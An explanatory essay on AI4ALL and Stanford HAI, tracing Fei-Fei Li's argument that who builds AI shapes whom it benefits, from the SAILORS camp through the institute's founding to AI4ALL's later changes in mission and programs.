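# AI4ALL, Stanford HAI and the argument that who builds AI shapes whom it benefits

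## Where did AI4ALL and Stanford HAI come from?

AI4ALL and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) are two separate American organizations that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li helped to found. They share the claim that AI reflects the people who make it, so a wider range of people must make it if it is to benefit everyone. As Li put it in Stanford HAI's *AI4ALL* (2020), an article about the nonprofit, "Where AI is going depends on the humans behind it." AI4ALL is a national nonprofit, dating from 2017, that trains students in AI to broaden the range of people who build it. Stanford HAI is a university institute, launched in March 2019, where scholars from many fields work on AI research, education and policy.

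AI4ALL started with high school students and now works with undergraduates. Its free online program, Ignite, puts students from different colleges into teams with mentors from industry (Penn State, 2026). One team trained a model to tell seizures from other brain activity. Stanford HAI absorbed the university's data science initiative in May 2026 and has a network of more than 400 scholars, according to its article *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026).

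### Li, ImageNet and algorithmic bias

Li is known in the field for ImageNet, a very large database of labeled photographs. In the mid-2000s, a computer vision researcher might write one algorithm to recognize dogs and another to recognize cats. Li suspected that the problem was too little data. A child learns to see by looking at countless things, and perhaps a computer could too. Hempel (2018), in *Fei-Fei Li's Quest to Make AI Better for Humanity*, describes how Li's team paid tens of thousands of online workers to tag pictures, with labels from "mammal" to "star-nosed mole", and included pictures with known answers to catch anyone clicking at random. The database held 3.2 million images when the team published it in 2009 and later grew to about 15 million.

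ImageNet mattered because of a contest, begun in 2010, in which researchers competed to see whose program could best identify its pictures. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won easily with a deep neural network, a program that learns layers of patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. By 2017 the error rate had fallen from 15 percent to under 3 percent. This approach, called deep learning, became the basis of modern AI.

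Li joined Stanford in 2009 and directed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) from 2013 to 2018. From January 2017 to September 2018, she was on sabbatical at Google as a vice president and chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, according to Stanford AIMI, the university's center for AI in medicine. She was therefore a leading figure in the field she was criticizing, and she had a laboratory she could open to students and had worked in the industry.

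A program that learns from examples can do worse on cases that those examples leave out. Suppose a company with 900 male and 100 female employees installs a camera that unlocks the front door when it recognizes a face, and the program learned mostly from photographs of men. One morning it wrongly shuts out 9 of the men and 10 of the women. Its overall error rate is only 1.9 percent, but a woman is ten times as likely as a man to be shut out. This is an example of algorithmic bias, which means systematically worse or less fair results for some groups of people than for others, whether or not anyone intends them.

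The builders of such a system (the people who research, design, train and deploy it) choose the photographs, run the tests and decide when the product is good enough. If they are nearly all men and test the door on themselves, it will open almost every time. This is the simplest version of Li's worry, and it doesn't settle whether the team needs a woman or only needs to count the errors for women separately, which a team of men could also do.

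### A summer camp at Stanford

Hempel writes that just after Hinton's victory, Li began to think about how few of her peers were women. In an interview for New America's *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics*, Li recalled two crises around 2014. The first was public talk of Terminators, with prominent people warning that AI could doom humanity. The second was in her daily working life, where she was for a long time the only woman on the AI lab's faculty, and women made up at best a tenth of the technical crowd at conferences. She came to believe that the second crisis bore on the first, and that anyone worried about what AI will become should look at its creators, because their values go into it, or at least they have a huge part in its design.

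The camp was the idea of Olga Russakovsky, a doctoral student of Li's who had once been the only woman in her lab. EdTech Magazine's *Stanford University's Artificial Intelligence Summer Camp Expands the World of Computer Science* (2016) reports that she wanted to make an impact beyond writing another research paper, and dates the start to 2014. AI4ALL's history gives early 2015. If so, the founders moved fast, because the application deadline on the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's flyer for the first camp was April 22, 2015. The third founder was Rick Sommer, who ran Stanford's programs for pre-college students. They called the camp SAILORS, short for the laboratory's Outreach Summer program.

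The camp was free, lasted two weeks and admitted girls about to enter tenth grade. All three founders co-wrote *Towards More Gender Diversity in CS through an Artificial Intelligence Summer Program* (Vachovsky, Wu and colleagues, 2016), which describes the problem the camp was meant to address. In 2011 women earned 17.6 percent of American bachelor's degrees and 20.2 percent of doctorates in computer and information sciences. The paper identifies three barriers that the camp could do something about before the girls reached college: too little early exposure to technical ideas, a narrow picture of what computer scientists do, and a lack of support from faculty and other girls.

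The girls had breakfast with a professor, heard a lecture, and then worked through one of its technical ideas with graduate students. They also had sessions on teamwork and responding to microaggressions. Each girl spent the two weeks on a single research project with a humanitarian purpose. One group wrote software to tell from video whether a doctor had used the hand sanitizer before entering a room. Another sorted real tweets from Hurricane Sandy to find people asking for food. A third worked on telling tumors from normal tissue by their gene activity, and the fourth worked on steering small robotic cars around a network of roads.

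The camp drew 213 applications for 24 places. Admission did not require programming experience, but every girl who got in had some. All had high grades, and most had entered several science fairs. About three quarters of the applicants were Asian, and all but two of the girls who came lived in California. Vachovsky and colleagues say that the pilot did not reach low-income, African American or Latino students. In its first year, SAILORS served girls who were already doing very well in math and science, so it broadened the field only by gender.

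Vachovsky and colleagues present social purpose as a way to recruit girls, arguing that more of them will want to study AI if they see that it can help people. They do not argue that recruiting these girls would change how AI turns out, but Li was making that argument by the second camp. She told The Stanford Daily, in *Artificial intelligence camp bridges STEM gender gap* (2016), that SAILORS rested on the hypothesis that a humanistic mission would attract more diverse students, and "in turn, their values and perspectives are injected into the technology". Schaffhauser's *Stanford Hosts AI Camp for Girls* (2016) reports that Li told the new group on the camp's first day that AI could become the "Terminator next door" or take a more humane direction, depending on the people doing the research.

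These are two hypotheses, and the first could be true even if the second is false. A camp can find out within a few years whether a humanitarian theme attracts girls. Whether their values later shape the technology depends on the jobs they get and how much say they have there, which a two-week camp can't observe.

### From camp to national nonprofit

By 2016 the camp had far more applicants than it could take. That summer's 24 girls came from 20 states and three countries, and included the daughter of Rab Govil, a technology executive and investor. Govil liked what he saw and joined the three founders. He brought money and experience in starting and scaling companies, and helped develop a strategy for a national organization. Li, Russakovsky, Sommer and Govil became its founding board.

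AI4ALL's early funding came through people who already knew Li's work. Li met Melinda French Gates in the fall of 2016, and French Gates coordinated an early funding round, according to Stanford HAI's *Bill Gates joins graduates of Stanford AI4ALL in a fireside chat* (2019). French Gates gave through her company, Pivotal Ventures. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Lori Huang gave through their foundation. AI4ALL said it would use the gifts to start programs for high schoolers at more universities, make grants for outreach and mentor alumni to keep them in the field.

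The donors gave slightly different reasons. Gates repeated Li's diagnosis almost exactly, warning that without women and people of color doing the technical work, "we will bias systems", and that undoing the bias a decade or two later might be close to impossible. The Huangs said that advancing AI needs a diverse community of thinkers. Their argument is about talent and would hold even if the makeup of the workforce had no effect on bias.

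With this backing, the board hired a staff in 2017. The founding chief executive, Tess Posner, was a social entrepreneur who had worked on career paths for people from marginalized groups. A second camp opened at the University of California, Berkeley, that year. Four more universities joined in 2018, and the camps had 150 students in total that summer. The nonprofit also began to serve groups that the pilot had missed. AI4ALL's *Our Story* lists Black, Hispanic and Latinx, and Indigenous students among those its summer programs served, as well as women and students with financial need.

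The nonprofit AI4ALL was a new organization, though accounts of this period often say that SAILORS "became" AI4ALL. The camp stayed at Stanford, where SAIL kept running it under the name Stanford AI4ALL. Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Stanford AI4ALL* says the new name reflects a partnership between the laboratory and the nonprofit.

### The driveway conversation

The institute began in the same summer as the second camp. John Etchemendy, then Stanford's provost (its chief academic officer), was buying the house behind Li's, and the two talked in her driveway. Etchemendy is a philosopher and logician who had been encouraging humanities scholars at Stanford to take up new technology. Li told him it was time to do the reverse and bring the humanities and social thinking into tech.

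Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019) says Li was struck that the people building the future all seemed to come from similar backgrounds. She meant that they had trained in math, computer science and engineering, that too few philosophers, historians or behavioral scientists influenced what they made, and that very few of them were women or people from underrepresented groups. Li treated the lack of disciplinary and demographic diversity as a single problem, which kept the discussion of AI on engineering and algorithms when it should have been about everyone's future.

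Li and Etchemendy published this story for the institute's launch, nearly three years after the event, and founders' stories tend to get neater with time. But Li's public comments in 2016 fit it. Besides her remarks at the camp, Fortune (2016) reported her saying that summer that a computer reading every article on AI and pulling out the names quoted would rarely find a woman. Li was certainly making the demographic half of the complaint by then, after a year of work on it at SAILORS. The driveway story adds only the other half, about philosophers and historians.

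The talks went on for months and continued after Li moved to Google. At Google Cloud she saw how much money the industry was putting into AI and met customers from every sector who wanted to use it. She came away more committed to an institute at Stanford. She dates both the groundwork for the institute and the founding of AI4ALL to early 2017. That year she took the idea to Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist and Stanford's new president, and brought in two computer scientists, James Landay, who studies how people interact with computers, and Chris Manning, who works on machine learning and language. When Etchemendy stepped down as provost that year, Li asked him to direct the project with her.

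They then recruited Russ Altman from bioengineering, the economist Susan Athey, Surya Ganguli, who works across physics and neurobiology, and Rob Reich from political science and philosophy. Only three of the eight were computer scientists. This directly addressed the shortage of disciplines, since a university already employs economists and philosophers and only has to involve them. The demographic shortage takes longer to fix because many of the missing people have not yet trained in the field. The camps were trying to reach them at 14 or 15.

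Li was making the case in public by the fall of 2017. Asked why AI needed more women, she gave three reasons in *Put Humans at the Center of AI* (Knight, 2017). She said that the industry needs a bigger workforce and that diverse groups find more creative solutions. Her third reason was moral, that a technology meant for everyone will very probably be biased if its developers come from only part of society. Five months later she made the argument to a much larger audience in an op-ed for *The New York Times*.

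## What does Li mean by human-centered AI, and why do its builders matter?

The op-ed came out on March 7, 2018, while Li was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud. Google republished the newspaper text as *How to make AI that's good for people*. Most of its roughly one thousand words are about what AI should do for people. Very few are about who builds it, although Li had been arguing that this matters since the Stanford camp.

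Li begins by objecting to the word "artificial". She argues that people make AI, intend it to behave like them, and are affected by it, so human concerns should guide it. She calls this approach human-centered AI and gives it three goals.

### The three goals

The first goal is for AI to reflect more of the depth of human intelligence. Li gives an example from her own lab, where a program that wrote captions for photographs described a bronze statue of a man on a horse as "a man riding a horse". The same program correctly described zebras grazing beneath a rainbow, but did not convey that the scene was beautiful. Today's models can recognize a statue, so the first example is dated. Li worried more generally that a machine with such a narrow view of the world would be bad at anticipating what people need.

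Li expects much of the remedy to come from outside computer science, as help has before. Deep learning goes back to the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered how a hierarchy of neurons in a cat's visual cortex responds to what the cat sees. Li's own ImageNet grew out of WordNet, a project by the linguist and cognitive scientist George Miller to organize the concepts of English. These examples support bringing in other academic fields as well as more women, since a team of women trained only in engineering would presumably also have missed the bronze.

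The second goal is augmentation, using AI to extend what people can do instead of replacing them. In surgery, Li imagines software and specialized hardware that keep track of mundane tasks and guard against fatigue and distraction, while the surgeon concentrates on work that takes dexterity and adaptability. In senior care, sensors could monitor drug doses and run through safety checklists, leaving caretakers more time for the people they look after. In 2019 Li told New America that she was promoting the same approach in education, sustainability and manufacturing.

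Interviewed by Frueh in *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values* (2024), Li described three decades of caring for an ailing parent as home nurse, translator and case manager. The experience convinced her that senior care has too few workers. That makes it a favorable case for augmentation, because where nurses are scarce, software that saves their time is less likely to put anyone out of work.

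The third goal is that concern about AI's effect on people should guide its development at every step. Li introduces this goal as her response to job losses, which she says no amount of ingenuity will fully prevent. She then extends it to bias against underrepresented groups, privacy and the rivalry between countries over AI.

Li ends by asking universities to connect computer science with the social sciences and humanities through shared projects and courses. She asks governments to encourage computer science education, especially among girls, racial minorities and other groups whose perspectives are underrepresented in AI. She also asks companies to match their heavy investment in algorithms with ethical policies. This last request is mild, since she does not propose a law, an outside check or a limit on what a company may build. She was an executive at one of the companies concerned when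 she made it.

Li's op-ed addresses which groups of people get to build AI in only one sentence, her request to governments. She lists bias as a danger but does not trace it to the makeup of the workforce. In the last paragraph she writes that "No technology is more reflective of its creators than AI", and that machine values are human values. She uses this to argue that people will always be responsible for what AI does, though it would also be a good reason to care who the creators are.

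### Why the builders matter

Li testified to Congress on June 26, 2018, at a hearing officially recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Her written statement was on AI4ALL's letterhead, and AI4ALL's *Fei-Fei Li speaks about AI on Capitol Hill* introduced her as the organization's co-founder. In *House Science Committee Testimony*, Li said that people inspire AI, people create it and, most importantly, it has an impact on people, which she called a profound responsibility.

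That fall she repeated her 2017 warning about a narrow workforce and bias. WIRED's *Researchers Call for More Humanity in Artificial Intelligence* reported her view that a field dominated by men and by white people has a higher chance of producing technology that repeats historical biases. On this view, a broader workforce makes biased technology less likely but doesn't rule it out. AI4ALL was less cautious in a statement of its aims from about 2021 or 2022. It wrote that when people of all identities and backgrounds build AI together, the results "better reflect society at large".

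These scattered statements fit together as an argument in four steps:

1. Builders choose which problems AI works on, what data it learns from and which tests it has to pass.
2. Those choices carry the builders' values and blind spots.
3. Today's builders are alike. Men and white people dominate the field, and so do people with a technical education.
4. So AI serves some people better than others, and tends to serve people like its builders best.

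Even a builder's small technical decision can hurt someone the builder never thought about. Peters, Doane and Glickman mention missing data in a 2026 account of what AI4ALL teaches in Ignite. A builder can fill gaps in a table with the mean or the median of the other values, and the choice can introduce bias.

Suppose a college uses a program to decide who gets financial aid. Five applicants report family incomes of $20,000, $25,000, $30,000, $35,000 and $390,000, and a sixth leaves the line blank. The median income is $30,000, but the mean is $100,000 because of one rich family. If the builder fills the gap with the mean, the program will treat the sixth applicant as well off and probably deny the aid. If the families who leave that line blank mostly have irregular pay and no paperwork, the program will keep turning down some of the poorest applicants.

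Nobody in this example meant harm. A builder whose parents were paid in cash might have asked why the line was blank, but so might an economist who studies poverty or a careful statistician from a rich family. From this example, it is easy to believe that builders' choices matter, but harder to say whether background, training or care makes the difference.

Li's remedy also doesn't follow from the four steps alone. Even if AI best serves people like its builders, newcomers will change that only if they make different choices and have enough influence. For example, a junior engineer who prefers the median can't do much if her manager has chosen the mean.

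### Two kinds of diversity, and two reasons to want it

In the driveway conversation, Li treated the lack of demographic and disciplinary diversity as one problem. By the fall of 2018, according to WIRED, she was working on demographic diversity through AI4ALL and disciplinary diversity through a new initiative at Stanford.

A team can easily have a mix of disciplines without a mix of backgrounds, or the reverse. A company could hire a philosopher, a lawyer and a doctor who all grew up in the same rich suburb, or engineers from every background who all took the same courses. The two teams would probably catch different mistakes. In the financial aid example, the economist knows about undocumented income from research, and the builder whose parents were paid in cash knows about it from home.

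Evidence that AI benefits from a mix of disciplines is not automatically evidence that it benefits from a mix of genders. The op-ed's best examples of outsiders improving AI are Hubel, Wiesel and Miller. These examples support Li's case for bringing in other disciplines, but not her case about gender, since all three were men.

Li has two different reasons for wanting demographic diversity. One is fairness to people who would like to build AI and don't get the chance. In Caltech's *It's on Us* she calls it unthinkable that such an influential technology has such an imbalance in who takes part, and says that AI belongs to everyone, not to Silicon Valley or the tech giants. The other reason is that users would get better AI. AI4ALL's statement from 2021 or 2022 sensibly put a diverse workforce and better AI under separate headings. If women held half the jobs in AI and the products stayed the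 same, the field would be fairer to women who wanted those jobs, but users would gain nothing. Someone who doubts that a builder's background affects the product can therefore still support AI4ALL for the sake of its students.

### Recruiting by purpose

Li also believes that how people present AI affects who wants to build it, which was the idea behind recruiting for SAILORS with humanitarian projects. In the a16z podcast *When Humanity Meets A.I*, she argues for putting more humanistic thinking into algorithms, instead of celebrating only "geekiness" and "nerdiness". Following this advice would probably also change how the field looks to a fifteen-year-old girl wondering whether she belongs in it.

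AI4ALL used the camp's recruiting idea in its national programs. In a 2017 opinion piece for Education Week, the nonprofit wrote that students need only a few weeks of basic training before they can start on humanitarian projects, and that at least a third of its about 100 alumni had created their own AI programs. That is impressive, and those alumni may bring in others. But these students had already chosen an AI camp. To find out whether the humanitarian theme made the difference, AI4ALL would have to compare them with students who got a purely technical invitation.

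### The market objection

On the day the op-ed appeared, Anthony Picciano, who blogs at the City University of New York, called Li's argument valid but doubted that the world would follow it. He quoted Joseph Aoun, the president of Northeastern University and author of a book on education in the age of AI: "If technology can replace human beings on the job, it will." Picciano argued that some people may take Li's humanistic approach, but nobody can monitor and control what businesses do in an international free market.

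Senior care shows the difficulty of building AI that enhances people rather than replacing them. A care home might have twelve caretakers who each spend a third of their time on drug doses and checklists. If the home installs sensors that take over this work, it frees as many hours as four full-time caretakers work. The manager can give those hours to the residents, as Li hopes, or dismiss four people and leave the residents with as much attention as before. The sensors are the same in both cases, and they spare every remaining caretaker some dull work. Whether they enhance people or replace them depends on the manager and on the prices that competing homes charge.

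Li's third goal covers this case, because anyone guided by concern for AI's effect on people would count the four lost jobs as a harm. But it gives the manager no reason to put that concern first when a competitor has already cut its staff. Different incentives might provide one. Aoun writes that stopping owners from adopting labor-saving technology would require changing the basic incentives of the market economy. Governments change incentives through taxes, subsidies and staffing rules, but Li did not ask for any of these in 2018.

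Li had moved somewhat closer to this answer by 2024. In the interview with Frueh, she said that higher productivity does not automatically lead to shared prosperity, and that policy can create incentives as well as regulate. The policy she was advocating, the National AI Research Resource, would give academic and nonprofit researchers computing power and data. That might help them design better tools for overworked nurses, but it wouldn't change the manager's calculations.

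The objection also weakens the argument about builders. If competition determines whether a company sells software that helps nurses or software that replaces them, a diverse team and a uniform team there may build much the same product. Builders probably have the most freedom in choices that competition barely affects, such as how to fill in missing values in a table.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

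Li now describes a broader field than the one she said "thoroughly lacks diversity" in the Caltech interview. In June 2026 she told *Scientific American* that AI's students and researchers are getting younger and coming "from all walks of life, globally". She also said that AI now involves collaborations across every field on a university campus, which changes who works in it. The only figure she gave in 2026 was a tenfold rise in attendance at the big conferences over five years, which doesn't show whether the share of women has changed. She sounded more worried about computing power, data and talent all concentrating in private companies.

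The most forceful recent version of this argument at AI4ALL comes from Carlos Pignataro, a former Cisco executive who joined its board in 2026. "Who leads and builds AI is inseparable from what that technology becomes," he said in AI4ALL's announcement. "Inseparable" is much stronger than anything in Li's 2018 remark about chances. He added that when AI's leaders reflect humanity, AI becomes more human-centered, in a self-reinforcing cycle. He did not explain the cycle, but Li's claims that a wider range of builders makes AI more humane, and that more humane AI attracts a wider range of builders, would produce one. By the same logic, a narrow group could keep making AI that appeals mainly to people like themselves.

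AI4ALL's official mission has become less about who builds AI. In late 2025 its mission was to ensure that "the next generation of AI leaders reflects humanity". By August 2026 AI4ALL had changed this to developing "leaders who shape AI for human good". Leaders who all came from the same background could fulfill the newer mission if their work did good.

Bo Young Lee, AI4ALL's chief executive, previously advised large companies on diversity and equity, according to AI4ALL's *A New Chapter*. Her *AI Won’t Decide Our Future. Our Institutions Will* (2026) moves further from the 2018 argument. She compares AI with the printing press. By her figures, about 90 percent of Europeans could not read when Gutenberg introduced movable type, and about 80 percent still could not 200 years later. Mass literacy came with free schooling in the nineteenth century. She expects AI to benefit people widely only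 if schools, employers and governments make similar choices.

Lee draws this partly from AI4ALL's experience. Its students picked up the technical ideas quickly, but were then held back by internships that were hard to find out about, informal networks they didn't belong to and employers who wanted elite credentials. "We learned that skills alone are not enough," she writes. She concludes that classrooms, hiring systems and public budgets, not code, will determine the future of AI. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Li's statement that technology reflects its creators. The two views are compatible if institutions decide who gets to be a creator and how much say creators have, and Lee's account of her students suggests that she sees it this way.

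Many of the people AI affects will never build it, but AI4ALL's *Our Vision for AI* calls for those it affects most to shape it. They would include the elderly patient whose doses a sensor is checking. In 2026 the nonprofit began asking young people for their views as well as training them, which would let them be heard without becoming engineers. A call for contributions in its *News and Stories* observes that conversations about AI default to technologists, policy experts, chief executives and investors, and asks about people who are still in school or applying for a first job.

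AI4ALL addressed control more directly that year in an essay called "Who Gets to Own the Pause Button?" It opens with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling on labs and governments to "pace the frontier", and with Sam Altman of OpenAI agreeing within hours. In September, THE Journal's *AI Giants* (2026) reported a similar change of mind among industry leaders, who for years had raced to build AI while warning that it could become dangerous. Amodei and Altman could offer to slow down because they run the companies. A more diverse engineering staff at Anthropic or OpenAI would not, by itself, give the engineers that power, and it would give the public none.

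## What part has AI4ALL played in Stanford HAI?

AI4ALL has been a minor partner of Stanford HAI since the institute's launch. Stanford HAI is mainly an attempt to connect computer science with the social sciences and humanities, as Li asked universities to do in her op-ed. Its documented dealings with AI4ALL are a partnership announced at the launch, one internship program, help with the Stanford camp, and Li's involvement in both organizations.

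### From three goals to three principles

By the fall of 2018, Stanford had announced a Human-Centered AI Initiative to create the institute. Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* bases the plan on three ideas, the same three goals as the op-ed in a different order. Li and Etchemendy rephrased them as principles in their essay for Stanford HAI's launch on March 18, 2019. They capitalized the key words, Human, Augment and Intelligence, so that the initials spelled HAI.

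| | Op-ed, March 2018 | Initiative, 2018 | Institute, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on people | Concern about AI's effect on people should guide its development | Developers should pair their work with ongoing study of its impact on society | Researchers must study and forecast AI's human impact and steer by it |
| Augmentation | AI should enhance people instead of replacing them | AI's ultimate purpose should be to enhance our humanity | Applications should augment what humans can do, not replace humans |
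| Intelligence | AI should reflect more of the depth of human intelligence | AI needs more of the human intellect's versatility, nuance and depth | AI needs an intelligence as subtle as the human kind |

The principle about AI's effect on people changed most. In the op-ed, the principle was to be concerned about that effect, which any company could do. The initiative changed it to studying the effect, and the institute added forecasting. This gave a university specific work to do, since economists can measure job losses and sociologists can interview the people who lost their jobs. But companies are free to ignore even a good forecast of job losses, so the market objection to the op-ed applies to the institute too.

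None of the principles concerns who builds AI. The initiative's announcement warns that biased machine learning can amplify prejudice, but it doesn't mention the gender or ethnicity of the people doing the work. It lists five goals: research across disciplines, a global network, training for AI leaders, real-world action and, "perhaps most important", a global dialogue on human-centered AI.

The institute launched with four goals. The first two were still research and a global network, which it would build through partnerships and regular symposia. The third was education for executives, policymakers, attorneys and journalists, along with programs to diversify the future AI workforce. The fourth, which Li and Etchemendy now called the most important, was real-world action, by which they meant hosting policy summits and forums. Global dialogue was no longer a separate goal, but much of it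 was now part of the fourth.

So the institute added the demographic half of Li's complaint to its stated aims between the initiative and the launch, as the last clause of its education goal. Li gave it far more weight at the launch, where she told an audience of more than 900 that "the creators of AI need to represent humanity," according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford's New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019). She said this would take diversity of gender, age, ethnicity and cultural background as well as discipline.

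By then the institute had already funded roughly 50 research projects, by Li and Etchemendy's count. *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the university's announcement by Adams, puts the number at roughly 55 teams. One project used an algorithm to decide where to settle refugees so that they would integrate better. Others aimed to improve intensive care, study how AI affects doctors' decisions, and design machine learning methods that need less data. Of the eleven examples in the launch essay, one was about detecting and correcting gender and ethnic bias in algorithms, and none was about who works in AI.

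### The documented ties

Adams names AI4ALL first among five organizations the institute planned to work with. The other four were AI100, a long-running study that issues periodic reports on AI; the AI Index, which tracks the field with data; the Center for AI Safety; and the Center for the Study of Language and Information. Of the five, only AI4ALL mainly taught young people.

The institute's most concrete commitment was a summer internship in AI research for AI4ALL's graduates. Li and Etchemendy wrote that the institute was sponsoring it to help the graduates keep up their interest and skills. This addressed a weakness of the camps, because a girl who attended SAILORS just before tenth grade still had three years of high school in which to lose interest in a subject her school probably didn't teach. The launch essay describes the internship in one sentence and doesn't give the number of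 places or the budget.

The institute also helped with the original camp. In 2020, SAIL led Stanford AI4ALL in collaboration with the national nonprofit, Stanford HAI and the university's pre-college office. The camp had grown from two weeks to three, although the pandemic forced it online that year. By then, according to Stanford HAI, 134 high schoolers had graduated from it, about a quarter of the graduates of all AI4ALL's camps. Stanford HAI's *People*, a later page about the camp's staff, gives the institute's email address for questions, so at some point the institute handled at least the camp's enquiries.

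Li is the strongest personal link because for several years she chaired AI4ALL's board while co-directing the institute. Sommer, who also sits on AI4ALL's board, is a weaker link because his work on pre-college programs connects the nonprofit to the university more than to the institute.

These ties don't give either organization control over the other, and they don't show that the two share money. Sponsoring an internship for AI4ALL's graduates is different from funding AI4ALL. AI4ALL's late 2025 list of funding partners included companies and foundations such as Capital One, Atlassian and Pivotal Ventures, but not Stanford HAI.

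The partnership was also small compared with the institute's other work. The institute started with 200 participating professors from all seven of Stanford's schools and planned to hire at least 20 more. It was preparing its first course for executives and its first AI boot camp for Congress, and choosing fellows in ethics, journalism and international security. It was to share a planned 200,000-square-foot building with a new data science institute. By May 2026 it had given out $60 million in research grants. Stanford HAI did not mention AI4ALL in its long account that month of what it had become.

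AI4ALL may have influenced Stanford HAI more than HAI influenced it, since Li was already running SAILORS when she proposed the institute to Etchemendy. Once the institute opened, it relied largely on AI4ALL and SAIL for outreach to women and minorities.

### The dispute over the faculty

Soon after the launch, critics objected that the faculty listed by the institute were overwhelmingly white and included no Black members. This was awkward for the institute because its co-director had just said that AI's creators need to represent humanity.

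Adams doesn't break down the 200 participating professors by race or gender, so the launch announcement can't show whether the charge is true. It does list the institute's leaders, advisory council and first distinguished fellows, a total of 41 people, counting each person once. Seven of them (17 percent) are women, about the same as women's share of American computer science degrees in 2011, which the founders of SAILORS had treated as a problem. The mix of disciplines was better, with fellows including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Hal Varian, and the journalist John Markoff.

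The advisory council was also narrow professionally, with 15 of its 17 members coming from companies or investment firms, including Google, Microsoft and Sequoia Capital. Kate Crawford, a researcher at NYU and Microsoft who studies AI's social effects, spoke at the launch about the lack of oversight in AI research. "Who is the 'we' that is responsible?" she asked. "Which communities will be represented?" An advisory council doesn't run an institute, but Stanford could have used its seats to represent more communities without waiting for anyone to earn a doctorate.

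The faculty list may only have shown the problem that the camps were meant to fix, since a new institute starts with the professors its university already has. That defense is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the hiring plan had addressed the problem. Adams describes a plan to hire faculty from many fields, with particular interest in people who worked between them, but doesn't mention gender or ethnicity.

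### AI4ALL leaves the summer camps

Meanwhile, AI4ALL was expanding beyond camps. In 2019 it released Open Learning, a free curriculum for high school teachers of any subject, which more than 4,500 teachers and students have used. In 2020 it started College Pathways, its first program for undergraduates, with two universities. Three years later the program had 16 partners. The summer camps had also reached 16 universities.

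Funding then tightened, and in late 2022 Emily Reid, who had become chief executive that year, laid off seven full-time employees, around 38 percent, which implies a staff of about 18. Reid explained in *Changes at AI4ALL* that layoffs and shrinking budgets were affecting the nonprofit's funders. She put the high school programs on hiatus to concentrate on college students seeking internships and research posts, where AI4ALL could have the most immediate impact.

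This was a sensible choice for a small organization, and it shortened the wait for results. An undergraduate might be building AI at a company within two years, whereas a 15-year-old is unlikely to do so in less than seven. But it also gave up the founders' reason for starting SAILORS with 15-year-olds, which was to reach girls before they had ruled out computer science. A program for undergraduates who want AI internships mostly reaches people who have already chosen the field.

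Some of the camps continued without the nonprofit. The Taskar Center for Accessible Technology at the University of Washington had been running one that focused on students with disabilities. According to the center's *UW AI4ALL*, the national organization paused its financial and administrative support in December 2022, and the center then redesigned the program around research and ran it alone. The program's high school students were meeting weekly in the fall of 2026. The University of California, San Francisco also ran a summer program under the AI4ALL name that year, for 12 students chosen from 41 applicants at three of the city's high schools (UCSF, 2026).

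It is less clear whether Stanford AI4ALL still runs. The program belonged to SAIL, so the nonprofit's retreat did not necessarily end it. The institute's staff page describes it in the present tense as a three-week online program under Juan Carlos Niebles of SAIL. But the page is undated and calls Li a co-director of the institute, a post she no longer holds, so it is poor evidence that the program ran in 2026.

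AI4ALL launched Ignite, a program for undergraduates, in 2024. Students spend 13 weeks on a team project, with weekly live workshops, and another seven weeks on résumés, applications and practice interviews. They then present their work to recruiters at a one-day online symposium. AI4ALL says Ignite has enrolled over 2,000 undergraduates from more than 170 colleges. The Stanford camp, by comparison, had 134 graduates after six summers. AI4ALL had reached more than 8,000 students across its programs by early 2026, according to its *2024-2025 Impact Report* (2026), which counts 1,339 highly engaged alumni, or about one in six.

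### New leaders and a new mission

Russakovsky succeeded Li as chair of AI4ALL's board while Reid was still chief executive and Ignite was already running, which puts the change between 2024 and early 2025. Li's profile on the institute's website still lists her as chairperson, but AI4ALL's *Our People* lists Russakovsky in that role, with Li, Sommer and Govil also on the board. All four founding board members therefore remain.

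The chief executive changed more often. Reid left in February 2025, and Tess Posner, the founding chief executive, returned as interim head until September. Bo Young Lee took over in October. The staff list on *Our People*, which dates from 2026 or later, doesn't include Lee or any other chief executive and gives no reason.

AI4ALL also changed how it described its purpose. In September 2018, when an executive from the accounting firm EY joined its advisory board, EY (2018) described it as a nonprofit "working to increase diversity and inclusion in artificial intelligence". Anyone could check progress toward that goal by counting the people in the field. That is harder to do with the 2025 wording about leaders who reflect humanity, and such a count is irrelevant to the current wording about human good.

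The description of Ignite changed in the same direction. In early 2025, AI4ALL said the program prepared "historically excluded AI talent" for internships, but it now simply says the program takes undergraduates.

AI4ALL has not attributed the new wording to any particular pressure. But its impact report mentions "political headwinds and shifting signals from employers" during 2024 and 2025, and Reid had already complained in 2022 that technology companies were dismantling their diversity teams. AI4ALL depends on corporate donors, so it had reasons to choose its words carefully. It may also have changed its mind about what matters, as Lee's essay on institutions suggests.

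AI4ALL will not run Ignite in 2027. In its notice, it says only that it is rethinking the program. The board published a message, "AI4ALL's Next Chapter", in 2026, a week after that summer's students had presented their projects. It began by praising them as the latest of more than 8,000 people trained over nearly ten years. Money was the cause in 2022, but assuming it is again would be a guess. The pause leaves AI4ALL without its main program for students. It still leads the Future of AI Education Council, a faculty group it set up in 2026 with a grant from Google.org to improve how colleges teach responsible AI. If the council succeeds, it could affect many more students than Ignite did, but AI4ALL would no longer choose them.

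### Li's posts and the price of AI

Li no longer runs Stanford HAI either. When the institute merged with Stanford's data science initiative in May 2026, James Landay stayed on as director. Li is the institute's founding director and a senior fellow, and she co-chairs its advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford. She took a separate post advising the university's current president, Jonathan Levin, on AI.

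In November she also took a job in industry, when the chipmaker AMD bought World Labs, an AI company she had co-founded, for $8.2 billion and made her an executive vice president and its chief scientist, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

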